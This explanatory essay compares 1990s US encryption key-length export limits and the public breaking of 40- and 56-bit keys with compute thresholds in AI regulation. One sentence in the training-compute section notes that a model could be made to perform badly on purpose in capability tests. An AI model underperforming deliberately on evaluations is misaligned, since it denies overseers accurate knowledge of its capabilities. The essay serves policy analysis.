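# How fixed technical thresholds go out of date: encryption key limits and AI training-compute cutoffs

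## What a technical threshold does and why it can go out of date

A technical threshold is a number written into a law to determine whether a product or an AI model falls under a rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, describes it as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies closer scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Lawmakers also use such rules outside computing. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened supervision, and US product safety law limits the lead in accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million.

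In the 1990s, US export rules set a threshold for the length of encryption keys, at first 40 bits and later 56. In the 2020s, rules on AI have set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model, at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in the United States and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. Computers and training methods kept improving after regulators picked these numbers.

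### Export licences and the appeal of a number

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for most commercial goods, software and technology. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for, according to BIS's introductory brochure, *Frequently Asked Questions to Export Licensing Requirements*. The means of transport generally makes no difference, so technology sent over the internet can also need a licence. The regulations also contain licence exceptions, which BIS defines as standing authorisations to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a licence.

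Once an exporter has to apply for a licence, officials use judgement, so a company signing a contract cannot be sure of the outcome. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the chapter of the regulations on processing applications, requires officials to consider the item, its intended use, the reliability of every party to the deal and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application, and a disagreement between agencies can go through three committees to the President. The time limit is 90 days, but several kinds of delay, including some checks on the recipient abroad, do not count towards it.

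The earlier question, whether the exporter has to apply at all, is handled differently. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which describes items largely by their technical characteristics and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Exporters can classify a product themselves by matching its specifications to an entry, as BIS's *What is an ECCN?* explains, or ask the agency, which has 14 days to answer. Most items outside the list need no licence for most destinations. The exporter remains responsible and faces administrative and criminal penalties for getting it wrong. Someone who knows the product can quickly check it against an entry worded "more than 40 bits", but would have to guess whether it counted as "dangerously strong encryption".

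Governments have written a preference for clear rules into export-control agreements and law. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a group of states that coordinate their export controls, covers arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its criteria for selecting the latter include the ability to make "a clear and objective specification of the item". In the US, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes. The Act also calls for rules flexible enough to adapt as circumstances change. These demands are in tension because a threshold that changes often is harder to plan around.

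For AI, there is a further reason to use a simple measure such as computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a developer can estimate the computation for a training run before it starts, at little expense, and that an outsider such as the company renting out the computers can verify the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Tests of what a model can do have none of these advantages. Nobody can run them until there is a model to test, and failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that it is absent. A developer could also make the model do badly on purpose. The timing matters for the law because a rule about how to secure a training run is of little use if the developer learns only afterwards that it applied.

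### Key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of ones and zeros, can read it. Key length is the number of bits in that string. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) compare a good cipher to a well-made combination lock. A burglar who cannot hear or feel the mechanism has to try one combination after another. Trying keys in this way until one works is called brute-force search.

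Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possibilities, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 2^56, about 72 quadrillion. Someone trying keys one by one has to test half of them on average. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would need, on average, about nine minutes to find a 40-bit key and nearly fourteen months to find a 56-bit key, because the sixteen extra bits multiply the work by 65,536. A machine twice as fast would halve both times, which has the same effect as removing one bit from every key.

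Lengthening a key adds far more work for an attacker than for the user. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, but Blaze and colleagues note that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one.

### Training compute and model weights

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot starts as a large arrangement of numbers that produces meaningless output. During training, a computer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. The resulting numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model.

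Training compute is the total number of operations, meaning single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication, that computers perform to train a model. It is usually abbreviated as FLOP, for floating-point operations. Like the distance on a car's odometer, it is a running total, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would take about a year to reach 10^26 operations.

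The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private and usually lets customers use the model over the internet. The distinction matters for export control because weights are easy to copy and transfer, and an export licence can do little to control them once they are public. The Bureau of Industry and Security observes that a thief can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly, and that having the weights makes it easier to remove the developer's safeguards.

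### The number as a proxy

A technical threshold uses a quantity that regulators can measure as a proxy for one that they cannot measure, or cannot measure in time. Lawmakers limit encryption key length because they are concerned about who can read a message, and they limit training compute because they are concerned about what a model can do and what harm might follow.

Several steps connect a threshold's number to what it stands for. In encryption, key length determines how many keys are possible. How long it takes to search them then depends on the speed of the available machines, and who can afford the search depends on what those machines cost. Only the first step is purely mathematical, since the others depend on the computer market. All of this assumes that the cipher has no flaw that would let an attacker skip the search. Blaze and colleagues make that assumption so that they can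 treat key length as a measure of strength, but they warn that cryptographers regard it as rash.

In AI, the link between training compute and risk is looser. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute correlates with loss (a score for how far a model's predictions miss the data), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. All three correlations are imperfect. Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

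The Bureau of Industry and Security made a narrower claim in 2025, that compute is a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It based this on a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture" (the design of the model before training). But researchers constantly change architectures and training methods, and the Bureau acknowledged in the rule that better measures of capability might become available.

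A threshold goes out of date when the number stays fixed but the link between what it measures and what it is meant to indicate changes. The measurement can still be accurate. A 40-bit key still has 40 bits, and exporters can keep complying and officials can keep checking without discovering that the limit no longer separates what it was meant to separate. The precision that made the number attractive applies only to the measurement, so it doesn't show whether the link still holds.

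A fixed threshold can go out of date for several reasons. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to search a given set of keys or carry out a given training run. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Experience may also show that a class of models is much more or much less harmful than people expected.

Sometimes the quantity a threshold measures becomes less important. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a growing shift of computation from training to inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions. A count of training operations leaves out the computation used for inference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, treats the computation used for pre-training, the large first stage of training, as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, and warns against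 tying rules to one particular use of computing power. Changing the threshold's value would not fix this problem, so the California report recommends that laws provide for changing the metric as well as the number.

### Permitted maximums and control triggers

The effect of an outdated threshold depends on whether it is a permitted maximum or a control trigger. A permitted maximum caps the strength of products that can be exported freely. Under the 40-bit limit, for example, companies could generally export mass-market encryption software with 40-bit keys, but needed case-by-case approval for anything stronger. A control trigger is a level above which duties or licence requirements begin, such as 10^26 operations for AI training.

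On paper the two look much the same, since in both cases people act freely below the line and carry extra obligations above it. They differ in how people respond. A seller of mass-market software has every reason to avoid case-by-case approval, so it builds the product to fit under the limit, and the legal maximum becomes the strength that ordinary customers get. A developer who wants the most capable model will normally train past a trigger and accept the duties that come with it. (Some developers may stop just short of the line, in which case a trigger begins to act like a maximum.)

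When technology improves, a permitted maximum leaves legal products too weak, which hurts the people who followed the rule. Suppose a country allows encryption with keys of up to 44 bits to be exported without a licence, and a company sells a payroll program abroad with 44-bit keys. At first, finding one key costs about $1 million in computer time. After the amount of computing that a dollar buys has doubled ten times, it costs less than $1,000. The program is still legal, but a customer's competitor can now afford to read the salaries. Adding ten bits to the key would restore the old level of protection and add almost nothing to the cost of running the program, but the company cannot export the longer key without a licence.

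A control trigger can fail by covering ordinary models. A law might require a safety report on every model trained with more than 10^24 operations, at a time when only three companies can pay for such a run and their models are the most capable in existence. Some years later, when chips are cheaper, a furniture retailer could train a model above the threshold to answer questions about deliveries. If two hundred other firms did something similar, the regulator's staff would spend their time reading reports on customer-service chatbots. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) argues that any static compute threshold will capture more models as time passes. As Heim and Koessler stress, cheaper chips do not make a model at the threshold any less capable, so a large number of covered models does not by itself prove that the threshold is too low. The retailer's report is wasted effort only if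 models trained with that much compute have turned out to pose little risk, or if society has learned to cope with them.

A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. Suppose that, under the same invented law, a research team finds a training method that needs a tenth of the computation. With 4 × 10^23 operations, the team can now train a model that is as capable of helping an intruder break into a computer network as one that took 4 × 10^24 operations by the old method. The law would require a safety report for the model trained the old way but not for the new one, because the new one's training computation is below the threshold.

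One threshold can produce both failures at once, and correcting one makes the other worse. Raising the threshold spares the retailer but lets more models like the research team's go unreported, while lowering it does the reverse. Heim and Koessler find that algorithmic progress gives reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. It could be lowered to keep it at the same level of capability, or raised because better methods also let small companies and academics build capable models, and they would struggle with the paperwork.

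One proposal would limit the damage from threshold errors by using compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger notification and closer examination, and later tests would decide what safeguards the model needs. This helps much more when the threshold catches a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one. A harmless model can be cleared after examination, with some extra paperwork, but a dangerous model below the threshold is never examined unless another rule requires it.

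Faster computers make the encryption allowed under a permitted maximum easier to break, so the limit always has to rise to keep users equally protected. Governments may still hesitate to raise it, because a higher limit also gives stronger encryption to people whose messages they want to read.

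## How faster computers made 40-bit and 56-bit keys breakable

Anyone who knows how many keys a machine can try in a second can work out how long a brute-force search will take. Since an attacker tries half of the 2^n possible keys on average, the average search time in seconds for an n-bit key, at r trials a second, is:

T = 2^(n−1) / r

The worst case takes twice as long as the average. An attacker with slow machines can, by luck, find the key sooner than one with fast machines, so the trial rate r is a better guide to an attacker's strength than the time a single search took.

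Brute-force search also splits easily between machines, because each can search its own range of keys independently. Blaze and colleagues point out that doubling the hardware halves the time needed to find a key, and that the cost per key stays the same as long as the owner keeps the hardware busy. An attacker's trial rate thus depends on the budget and on how many trials per second a dollar buys. Each time that number doubles, the key in effect loses one bit. Blaze and colleagues assumed one doubling every 18 months, a common version of the rule of thumb called Moore's law. On that assumption, after t years an n-bit key gives the protection that a key of n − t/1.5 bits gave at the start.

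A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer than a 40-bit key, so by this rule it should take 16 × 1.5 = 24 years to become as cheap to break as a 40-bit key was at the start. But volunteers broke a 56-bit key in June 1997, 22 months after programmers broke the 40-bit key of a Netscape browser session. The rule applies only if the attacker's budget and type of machine stay the same, and the people who ran these searches changed both.

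### What attackers could afford in 1996

Blaze's group of seven specialists included Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented public-key cryptography, and Ronald Rivest, who designed the RC4 cipher used in many exported products. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association with an interest in looser limits, supported the group's one-day meeting in November 1995.

Blaze and colleagues' estimates depend heavily on the type of hardware. An ordinary PC is poor value for key search because part of its price goes to a disk, memory and a video controller that do nothing to test keys. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that the buyer can configure for a particular job. They estimated that a $200 FPGA could test 30 million keys a second for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's 56-bit cipher. That was 1,000 times the speed of a PC at a tenth of the price. A chip designed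 solely for key search could test 200 million keys a second and cost $10, but only for a buyer who could pay for the engineering and order in quantity.

For the same money, the FPGA could test keys about 10,000 times as fast as the PC, and the custom chip more than a million times as fast. Each doubling of speed offsets one bit of key length, so switching from PCs to custom chips offset about 20 bits, as much as 30 years of improvement in PCs would. These figures count only the price of the chips, not circuit boards or design work, so the real advantage was smaller.

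The group then estimated average search times for attackers with different budgets, and the key length needed to keep each of them out in late 1995:

| Attacker | Budget | Hardware | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | Almost nothing | Idle computers | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hobbyist hacker | $400 | FPGA | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
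| Small business | $10,000 | FPGA | 12 minutes | 18 months | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | FPGA | 24 seconds | 19 days | 60 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chip | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | FPGA | 0.7 seconds | 13 hours | 70 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | Custom chip | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chip | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

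If the owner kept the machine busy for three years, breaking a 40-bit key would cost 8 cents with FPGAs and a tenth of a cent with custom chips. A 56-bit key would cost $5,000 with FPGAs and $38 with custom chips.

The group recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time. An attacker with a $10 million budget would need six years to find a 75-bit key, and one with $300 million would need 70 days, at about $19 million per key. For new systems, the group recommended 90 bits. It wanted data to remain safe for 20 years, because encryption products stay in use for years and the secrets they protect may have to last for years more. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles a little over 13 times in 20 years, and each doubling requires one more bit. The group allowed 14 extra bits, which brought 75 to 89, just under the recommended 90.

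Some of the hardware figures overstated what an attacker could do. Clayton's survey *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, last updated in 2001, cites work by Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, who programmed parts of several ciphers onto FPGAs. They estimated that finding one DES key a year would take $45,000 worth of chips, while the 1996 table implies $15,000. This threefold difference is equivalent to less than two bits of key length, so it barely affects the recommended lengths.

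Blaze and colleagues' prediction about the pace of change held up better. They expected that in ten years $10,000 would buy a machine able to find a DES key in less than a week. In 2006 researchers built COPACOBANA, a 120-FPGA machine that cost under $10,000. *Renting the Cracking Machine* (Curi Martínez and Ramele, 2026) reports that it took 8.7 days on average to find a key.

### Breaking 40-bit keys

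In July 1995 Hal Finney challenged the cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers who campaigned for strong encryption, to decrypt a recorded session between a Netscape browser and Netscape's server. The session used the version of the encryption that Netscape was allowed to export, which had 40 secret bits in the key. It contained an order from an invented customer, Mr Cosmic Kumquat of SSL Trusters Inc.

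Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, decrypted the order in August after an eight-day search. His announcement, which a mailing-list user called That Whispering Wolf (1995) forwarded in *SSL message broken*, lists about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at INRIA and two Paris colleges, the École Polytechnique and the École Normale Supérieure. Some of the machines were thirty times as fast as others. Together they averaged 850,000 keys a second, and at that rate the formula gives an average search of seven and a half days. Doligez wrote the program alone and ran it while most of the machines' users were on holiday. He concluded that the exportable protocol, which was supposed to be weak enough for governments to break but strong enough to resist amateurs, was too weak to resist amateurs.

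Doligez had already finished a doctorate by the time of this search, and the École Polytechnique had only lent computer time. Blaze and colleagues mistakenly credit "two French graduate students" at the college, and newspapers also described Doligez as a student there.

David Byers, in Sweden, had found the key less than two hours before Doligez, in a test that Adam Back, a British programmer, describes in *Another SSL breakage* (1995). Byers searched upwards from the lowest key while Eric Young, in Australia, searched the upper half. The key lay just below the middle, so between them they had to try more than 99% of the possible keys. Byers used a MasPar, a parallel computer with about 16,000 small processors, which tested 1.5 million keys a second, nearly twice the rate of Doligez's network. Finney confirmed both results in *Re: SSL challenge* (1995).

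Finney set a second challenge that August, and this time the cypherpunks searched together. According to Clayton, about 200 people took ranges of keys from a central server and found the answer in 31.8 hours, at an average of 4.5 million keys a second. Doligez took part, but Back and Piete Brooks, who ran the server in Cambridge, organised the search. Trei (2014), in *On 40-bit encryption*, recalled the cypherpunks' effort as taking "about 300 PCs, and three weeks", which matches neither of the 1995 searches.

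In January 1997 the encryption company RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths. Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the 40-bit key in just under three and a half hours (*Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, Goldberg 1997). The decoded message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." Goldberg had used about 250 idle machines on the university's network to test 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate the search would take five and a half hours on average, but Goldberg found the key after testing about a third of the possibilities.

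People sometimes confuse this search with an earlier result of Goldberg's. In September 1995, Goldberg and Wagner broke Netscape's encryption by exploiting how the browser generated random numbers for its keys (Goldberg, 1995, *Netscape SSL implementation cracked!*). Because the numbers were predictable, the attackers had far fewer keys to try, and a longer key would not have helped.

There was also a dispute about what a 40-bit search cost. Netscape said that decrypting one session would take at least $10,000 of computing time. In January 1996 a computer maker, Integrated Computing Engines, answered with a figure of $584, in a press release that Khare (1996), in *More about last Netscape SSL cracking*, forwarded. Andrew Twyman, an MIT undergraduate, had adapted Doligez's program to run on one of the company's $83,000 graphics computers. It tested about 830,000 keys a second and needed 7.7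 days on average. The company spread the purchase price over three years and charged for 7.7 days of it, leaving out labour and electricity. (*InfoWorld* reported that the company had broken 40-bit DES. Weinstein (1995), in *Re: Netscape 40-bit cracking*, writing from Netscape, put this down to an error by the magazine, since Finney's challenge used RC4.)

The 1996 table's figure of 8 cents is far below both of the others because it assumes FPGAs. It is probably too low for RC4, which takes longer to set up for each trial. Goldberg and Wagner concluded that ordinary software was the best way to attack that cipher. Blaze and colleagues thought such differences could add the equivalent of eight bits at most, which would raise the cost to about $20, still a small fraction of Netscape's estimate.

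### Breaking 56-bit keys

Cryptographers had been drawing up designs for machines to break DES since the 1970s. In 1993 Michael Wiener, later one of Blaze's co-authors, published a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average. But nobody had publicly built such a machine, and the first people to break DES in public used ordinary computers.

RSA's 1997 contest included a message encrypted with DES. Trei, who had been involved, describes the contest as a response to the government's move to a 56-bit limit. A volunteer project called DESCHALL gave out ranges of keys over the internet, and participants' computers tried them when idle. Its success was announced in June (New York Times, 1997). RSA repeated the DES challenge in 1998 and 1999. The trial rates and shares of keys below come from Clayton. The last column applies the formula to each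 rate to remove the effect of luck.

| Date | Searchers and machines | Keys per second | Keys searched | Time taken | Average time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | DESCHALL, up to 14,000 computers in a day | 4.8 billion | 51.8% | About 90 days | 87 days |
| Early 1998 | distributed.net, volunteers' computers | 19 billion | 88.4% | 39 days | 22 days |
| July 1998 | Deep Crack, one special-purpose machine | 89 billion | 24.8% | 56 hours | 4.7 days |
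| January 1999 | Deep Crack and distributed.net together | 199 billion | 22.2% | 22 hours 15 minutes | 2.1 days |

DESCHALL overcame the sixteen extra bits by searching faster and for longer. It tried about 5,600 times as many keys per second as Doligez had, which accounts for 12.5 bits, and ran for about 90 days instead of eight, which accounts for the other 3.5. If chip speeds doubled every 18 months, better chips would have added little more than one bit between the two searches. Recruiting strangers made the largest difference, adding nearly seven bits by giving DESCHALL 14,000 computers to Doligez's 120. The rest of the speedup came from newer machines and probably from easier trials, because each guess at the Netscape key involved two algorithms.

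The search cost the volunteers almost nothing because they used idle time on computers they already had. In October 1997 another volunteer group, later known as distributed.net, broke a 56-bit key for a different cipher, RC5, after more than eight months. The same group won the DES challenge of early 1998, although it had to try 88% of the keys.

A search that needs thousands of volunteers shows little about what a thief or a spy could do alone and in secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, built a machine better suited to that kind of attack. Its DES Cracker, nicknamed Deep Crack, cost $250,000 and contained 1,856 custom chips. Clayton calls it the first machine of its kind that anyone had acknowledged building and running, and adds that observers expected major governments to have had such machines for years.

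In July 1998 Deep Crack found a DES key in 56 hours after trying a quarter of the possible keys. Trying all of them would have taken more than nine days, so Curi Martínez and Ramele are wrong to write that it "exhausted the keyspace" in 56 hours. The following January Deep Crack and distributed.net's volunteers worked together and found a key in under 24 hours. RSA would have halved the prize if they had taken longer. Deep Crack tested a little under half of the keys they tried.

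At DESCHALL's peak, each participating machine tried roughly 500,000 keys a second, so matching Deep Crack would have taken nearly 180,000 such PCs. At $2,000 each, the PC price implied by the 1996 report, they would have cost about $355 million. An official or a bank that used the price of PCs to estimate the cost of breaking DES would have overestimated the cost to a determined attacker by a factor of about 1,400.

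Estimates based on hypothetical custom chips were wrong in the other direction. Blaze and colleagues expected $300,000 worth of them to find a DES key in three hours. Deep Crack cost slightly less and would have averaged 4.7 days, about 30 times as long after adjusting for cost. The estimate assumed chips made in quantity, while the foundation built a single machine, which may explain much of the gap. The difference is equivalent to about five bits of key length, enough to matter to someone deciding whether DES would last another few years. But 4.7 days was short enough to make 56-bit keys unsafe for any secret worth $250,000 or more.

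### The same keys on a recent graphics card

Graphics cards have since blurred the line between ordinary and special-purpose hardware. Manufacturers sell them to people who play video games, but each card has thousands of small processors working at once, which suits key search well. Tezcan and Leander (2025), in *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA*, list a measured rate for DES on one Nvidia RTX 4090 of 2^33.94 keys a second, or about 16.5 billion. Putting that rate into the formula gives:

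40 bits: T = 2^39 / 2^33.94 = 2^5.06 seconds, or about 33 seconds

56 bits: T = 2^55 / 2^33.94 = 2^21.06 seconds, or about 25 days

The 40-bit figure assumes that each key takes as long to test as a DES key. With 25 cards, an attacker could expect to find a 56-bit key in a day.

Better software would reduce these times considerably. Hashcat, a program for guessing passwords, can attack an old Windows password scheme in which each guess takes one DES encryption. *NVIDIA RTX 4090 Benchmark HC 7.0.0*, by the forum user slyexe (2025), reports 156.7 billion guesses a second on an RTX 4090, nearly ten times the academic rate. At that speed, a key search would take 3.5 seconds for 40 bits and under three days for 56. Guessing passwords differs slightly from searching every key, so these times are only an indication of what well-tuned code might reach.

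In results posted by afd (2025), in *[Benchmark] GeForce RTX 5090* and another user, the newer RTX 5090 made 184 billion and 210 billion guesses a second, at least twice Deep Crack's rate. Another forum member warned that the software might not have been properly tuned for the card. HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5090 Can Smoke An 8-Digit Password* gives the card's price as about $4,000.

These figures allow a rough check of the 18-month rule. A dollar spent on one of DESCHALL's computers in 1997 bought about 250 trials a second, again assuming $2,000 a machine, and a dollar spent on an RTX 5090 buys about 46 million at the lower benchmark speed. That is 17.5 doublings in 27.5 years, or one every 19 months. If the assumed price of the 1997 computers is wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time changes by only about a month. The RTX 5090 is only about 130 times as good per dollar as Deep Crack,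 a gain of seven bits in more than 26 years, because Deep Crack's custom chips were already far ahead of ordinary computers.

The choice of hardware can still make breaking DES look more expensive than it needs to be. In July 2026 Curi Martínez and Ramele estimated that finding a key on rented cloud computers would cost about $1.2 million on average. They rented 37 Amazon servers with ordinary processors, measured how fast the servers searched a tiny part of the key space, and extrapolated. Together the servers tried 108 million keys a second. Tezcan and Leander list a speed about 150 times higher for a single graphics card. The software was part of the problem, since each of a server's eight virtual processors tried only about 360,000 keys a second, fewer than one of DESCHALL's computers did in 1997. Curi Martínez and Ramele expect that moving the program to graphics cards would cut the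 cost by a factor of ten to a hundred.

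## How the legal key limits were raised and what the old ones left behind

In 1992 the US government began to let companies export mass-market encryption software with little formality if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. It raised the limit to 56 bits in two stages, in December 1996 and December 1998, and in January 2000 it opened most foreign markets to keys of any length. Each change came after people outside government had publicly broken keys at the old limit, and by December 1998 they had broken 56-bit keys too.

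### The 1992 agreement on 40 bits

US law then listed encryption with weapons on the State Department's Munitions List. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reviewed requests to export encryption and routinely turned them down. Representative Mel Levine introduced a bill to free all commercially available encryption programs from these controls, and the NSA then agreed to a compromise. On 17 July 1992 the administration reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group.

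Under the agreement, mass-market software could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if it used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council report, lists the detailed conditions. A program could not run the same data through both ciphers, and it had to prevent users from altering the encryption. It could use public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line, to exchange keys, but only with numbers of up to 512 bits. The State Department checked each product by sending the company a key and some sample data and inspecting the encrypted result.

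The limit mattered most to ordinary software buyers. Products built solely for banking transactions could use encryption of any strength, and foreign branches of US companies could usually get licences for encryption stronger than 40 bits, often 56-bit DES.

The agreement provided only a weak form of review. According to Reason, industry officials could meet the NSA twice a year to ask for looser rules. If they met that often, they had about nine meetings before the first increase in key length. The National Research Council's list of relaxations between 1992 and early 1996 includes faster licensing and better treatment of hardware, but the only longer key it lists is a 1995 proposal to allow 64 bits if an approved party held a copy of each key. The public had no formal say either, because the State Department had published the conditions in a newsletter rather than in the Federal Register,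 the government's official journal, and so could keep or change them without inviting comments.

A 40-bit key gave little margin of security even in 1992. In *NSA allows encryption*, Garfinkel quoted an estimate by Jim Bidzos, president of RSA Data Security, that a computer running 100 million instructions a second could break a message in a year. Avadis Tevanian, of the computer maker NeXT, thought a few hundred of its workstations could do it in a day. Tevanian's estimate was optimistic, because by Bidzos's figure a one-day search would take 365 computers running at 100 million instructions a second, and NeXT's were slower. But three years later, Doligez broke a message in eight days with about 120 workstations.

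### A proposal for a rising limit

In 1996 a National Research Council committee recommended that companies be able to export 56-bit DES as easily as 40-bit products. It also wanted the government to raise the limit "periodically as technology evolves".

Like Blaze and colleagues, the committee assumed that computers double in speed every 18 months. At that pace, the limit would have to rise by ten bits every 15 years to keep users equally protected, from 56 bits in 1996 to 76 in 2026. The recommendation does not include such a schedule or name anyone to decide on increases. Small increases would also not have helped makers of DES products, because DES has only one key length. It is usually strengthened by encrypting the data three times with different keys, which the committee wanted exporters to block. Products based on RC2 and RC4 could have followed a gradual schedule, because those ciphers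 accept keys of many lengths.

The committee chose DES partly because it was well known and free to use. Cryptographers had also studied it in public for 20 years without finding a practical shortcut for breaking it, and a replacement would need years to earn the same trust. The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, since only highly motivated and well-funded organisations would be able to search for its keys.

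The committee based that forecast on the wrong kind of machine, a general-purpose workstation rather than one built to break DES. It noted that a single workstation had found a 40-bit key in about a week and that a 56-bit key would take 65,536 times as long. For that workstation, an $83,000 graphics computer, this is about 1,250 years. Matching Deep Crack's average of 4.7 days would have taken some 98,000 of these computers, costing about $8 billion. Deep Crack cost $250,000 and was running two years after the committee reported. The committee may still have been right about everyday threats, which it expected to come mostly from insiders and small organisations. But a bank or an exporter with a wealthy rival could not rely on DES for anything like ten years.

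Congress later considered a limit that would have risen in steps. A 1999 Senate bill, S. 798, would have immediately freed products with keys of up to 64 bits. By January 2002 at the latest, it would also have freed products as strong as the government's planned replacement for DES, which was to have keys of at least 128 bits. The second step depended on a technical standard that Congress did not have to choose. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes this bill and a House bill, H.R. 850, as attempts to spread the strongest encryption. Neither became law, and in September 1999 the administration announced its own looser policy.

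### Fifty-six bits for firms that promised key recovery

The government first raised the limit in a rule dated 30 December (Federal Register, 1996). The rule let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop or sell products with key recovery, a condition the committee had not attached to 56-bit DES.

In a key-recovery system, an approved person or company, called a key recovery agent, holds a copy of the user's key or other information that unlocks the data. Officials with legal authority can then read the data without the user's cooperation. The promise covered the company's later products and the network of agents that would support them, but the 56-bit products themselves did not need key recovery.

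To qualify, a company had to submit its product for a one-time review, along with a business and marketing plan. Officials judged the plan on factors including the scale of the company's research on key recovery and how soon it would name an agent. The company then had to renew its permission every six months by showing that it had met the plan's milestones.

All these permissions were due to end on 31 December 1998. After that, companies could still repair products they had sold and, under licence, sell existing customers a reasonable number of extra copies. For new customers, the limit for exports without an individual licence would drop back to 40 bits. No change in computing could have justified a lower limit in 1999 than in 1997. The government was using the extra sixteen bits as a reward, which it planned to withdraw even if 40-bit keys had become still easier to break.

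### The end of the 56-bit limit

On 16 September 1998, before the two years were up, the administration announced that it would drop the key-recovery plans. Deep Crack had found its first DES key two months earlier. The new rule appeared in the Federal Register (1998) on 31 December, the day the old permissions were due to expire. After a technical review, companies could export 56-bit products to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Companies that already had approval for 40-bit mass-market software could upgrade it to 56 bits without another review.

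The same rule allowed keys of any length for certain customers, including foreign subsidiaries of US companies. In approved countries, these customers also included insurers, medical organisations and online merchants. The policy raised the limit for public-key encryption to 1,024 bits, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*.

Four weeks earlier, on 3 December, the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on limits of their own. The encryption section of their control list, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Information Security*, covered products with keys of more than 56 bits but exempted mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. The 64-bit limit loosened controls on hardware but placed a new restriction on mass-market encryption software, which the arrangement had not previously covered. The US Commerce Department welcomed this change as closing "a significant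 loophole", in a statement in the USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998).

The *Notice to Exporters* (1998) from Canada's Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade explained that this new mass-market limit would last for two years and that members could renew it only by unanimous consent. Any single government could therefore end the limit by refusing to renew it, whereas changing the list normally requires all the members to agree. Canada did not intend to apply the limit strictly even during those two years, and planned a general permit for mass-market software with keys of up to 128 bits.

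The members met in December 2000 and did not renew the limit. Sandy Harris, a cryptography enthusiast, checked the published list the next month and found the word "deleted" where the 64-bit condition had been (Harris (2001), in *Wassenaar question*). Volunteers did not publicly break a 64-bit key until July 2002, so this was the only key limit of the period that governments removed before anyone had shown it was too low. The expiry clause was probably only part of the reason, because the United States, which had welcomed the limit, had itself largely stopped relying on key length by then.

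On 14 January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, issued *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). The rule let companies export encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers after a technical review, but continued to exclude the same seven countries. Foreign governments could buy retail products, but other sales to them still needed a licence. A company whose product had already passed review could now lengthen the keys if a corporate official certified by letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed.

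### The lag between breaks and rules

The table lists each limit with the first public key search that broke a key of that length and the rule that lifted the limit. A second line for each limit shows a later or narrower event.

| Limit | Public break | Rule that lifted the limit | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | August 1995, in about eight days | 30 December 1996: 56 bits, with a key-recovery plan | 16 months |
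| 40 bits | August 1995, in about eight days | 31 December 1998: 56 bits, without a plan | 40 months |
| 56 bits | June 1997, in about 90 days | 14 January 2000: any length, for non-government customers | 31 months |
| 56 bits | July 1998, in 56 hours | 14 January 2000: any length, for non-government customers | 18 months |

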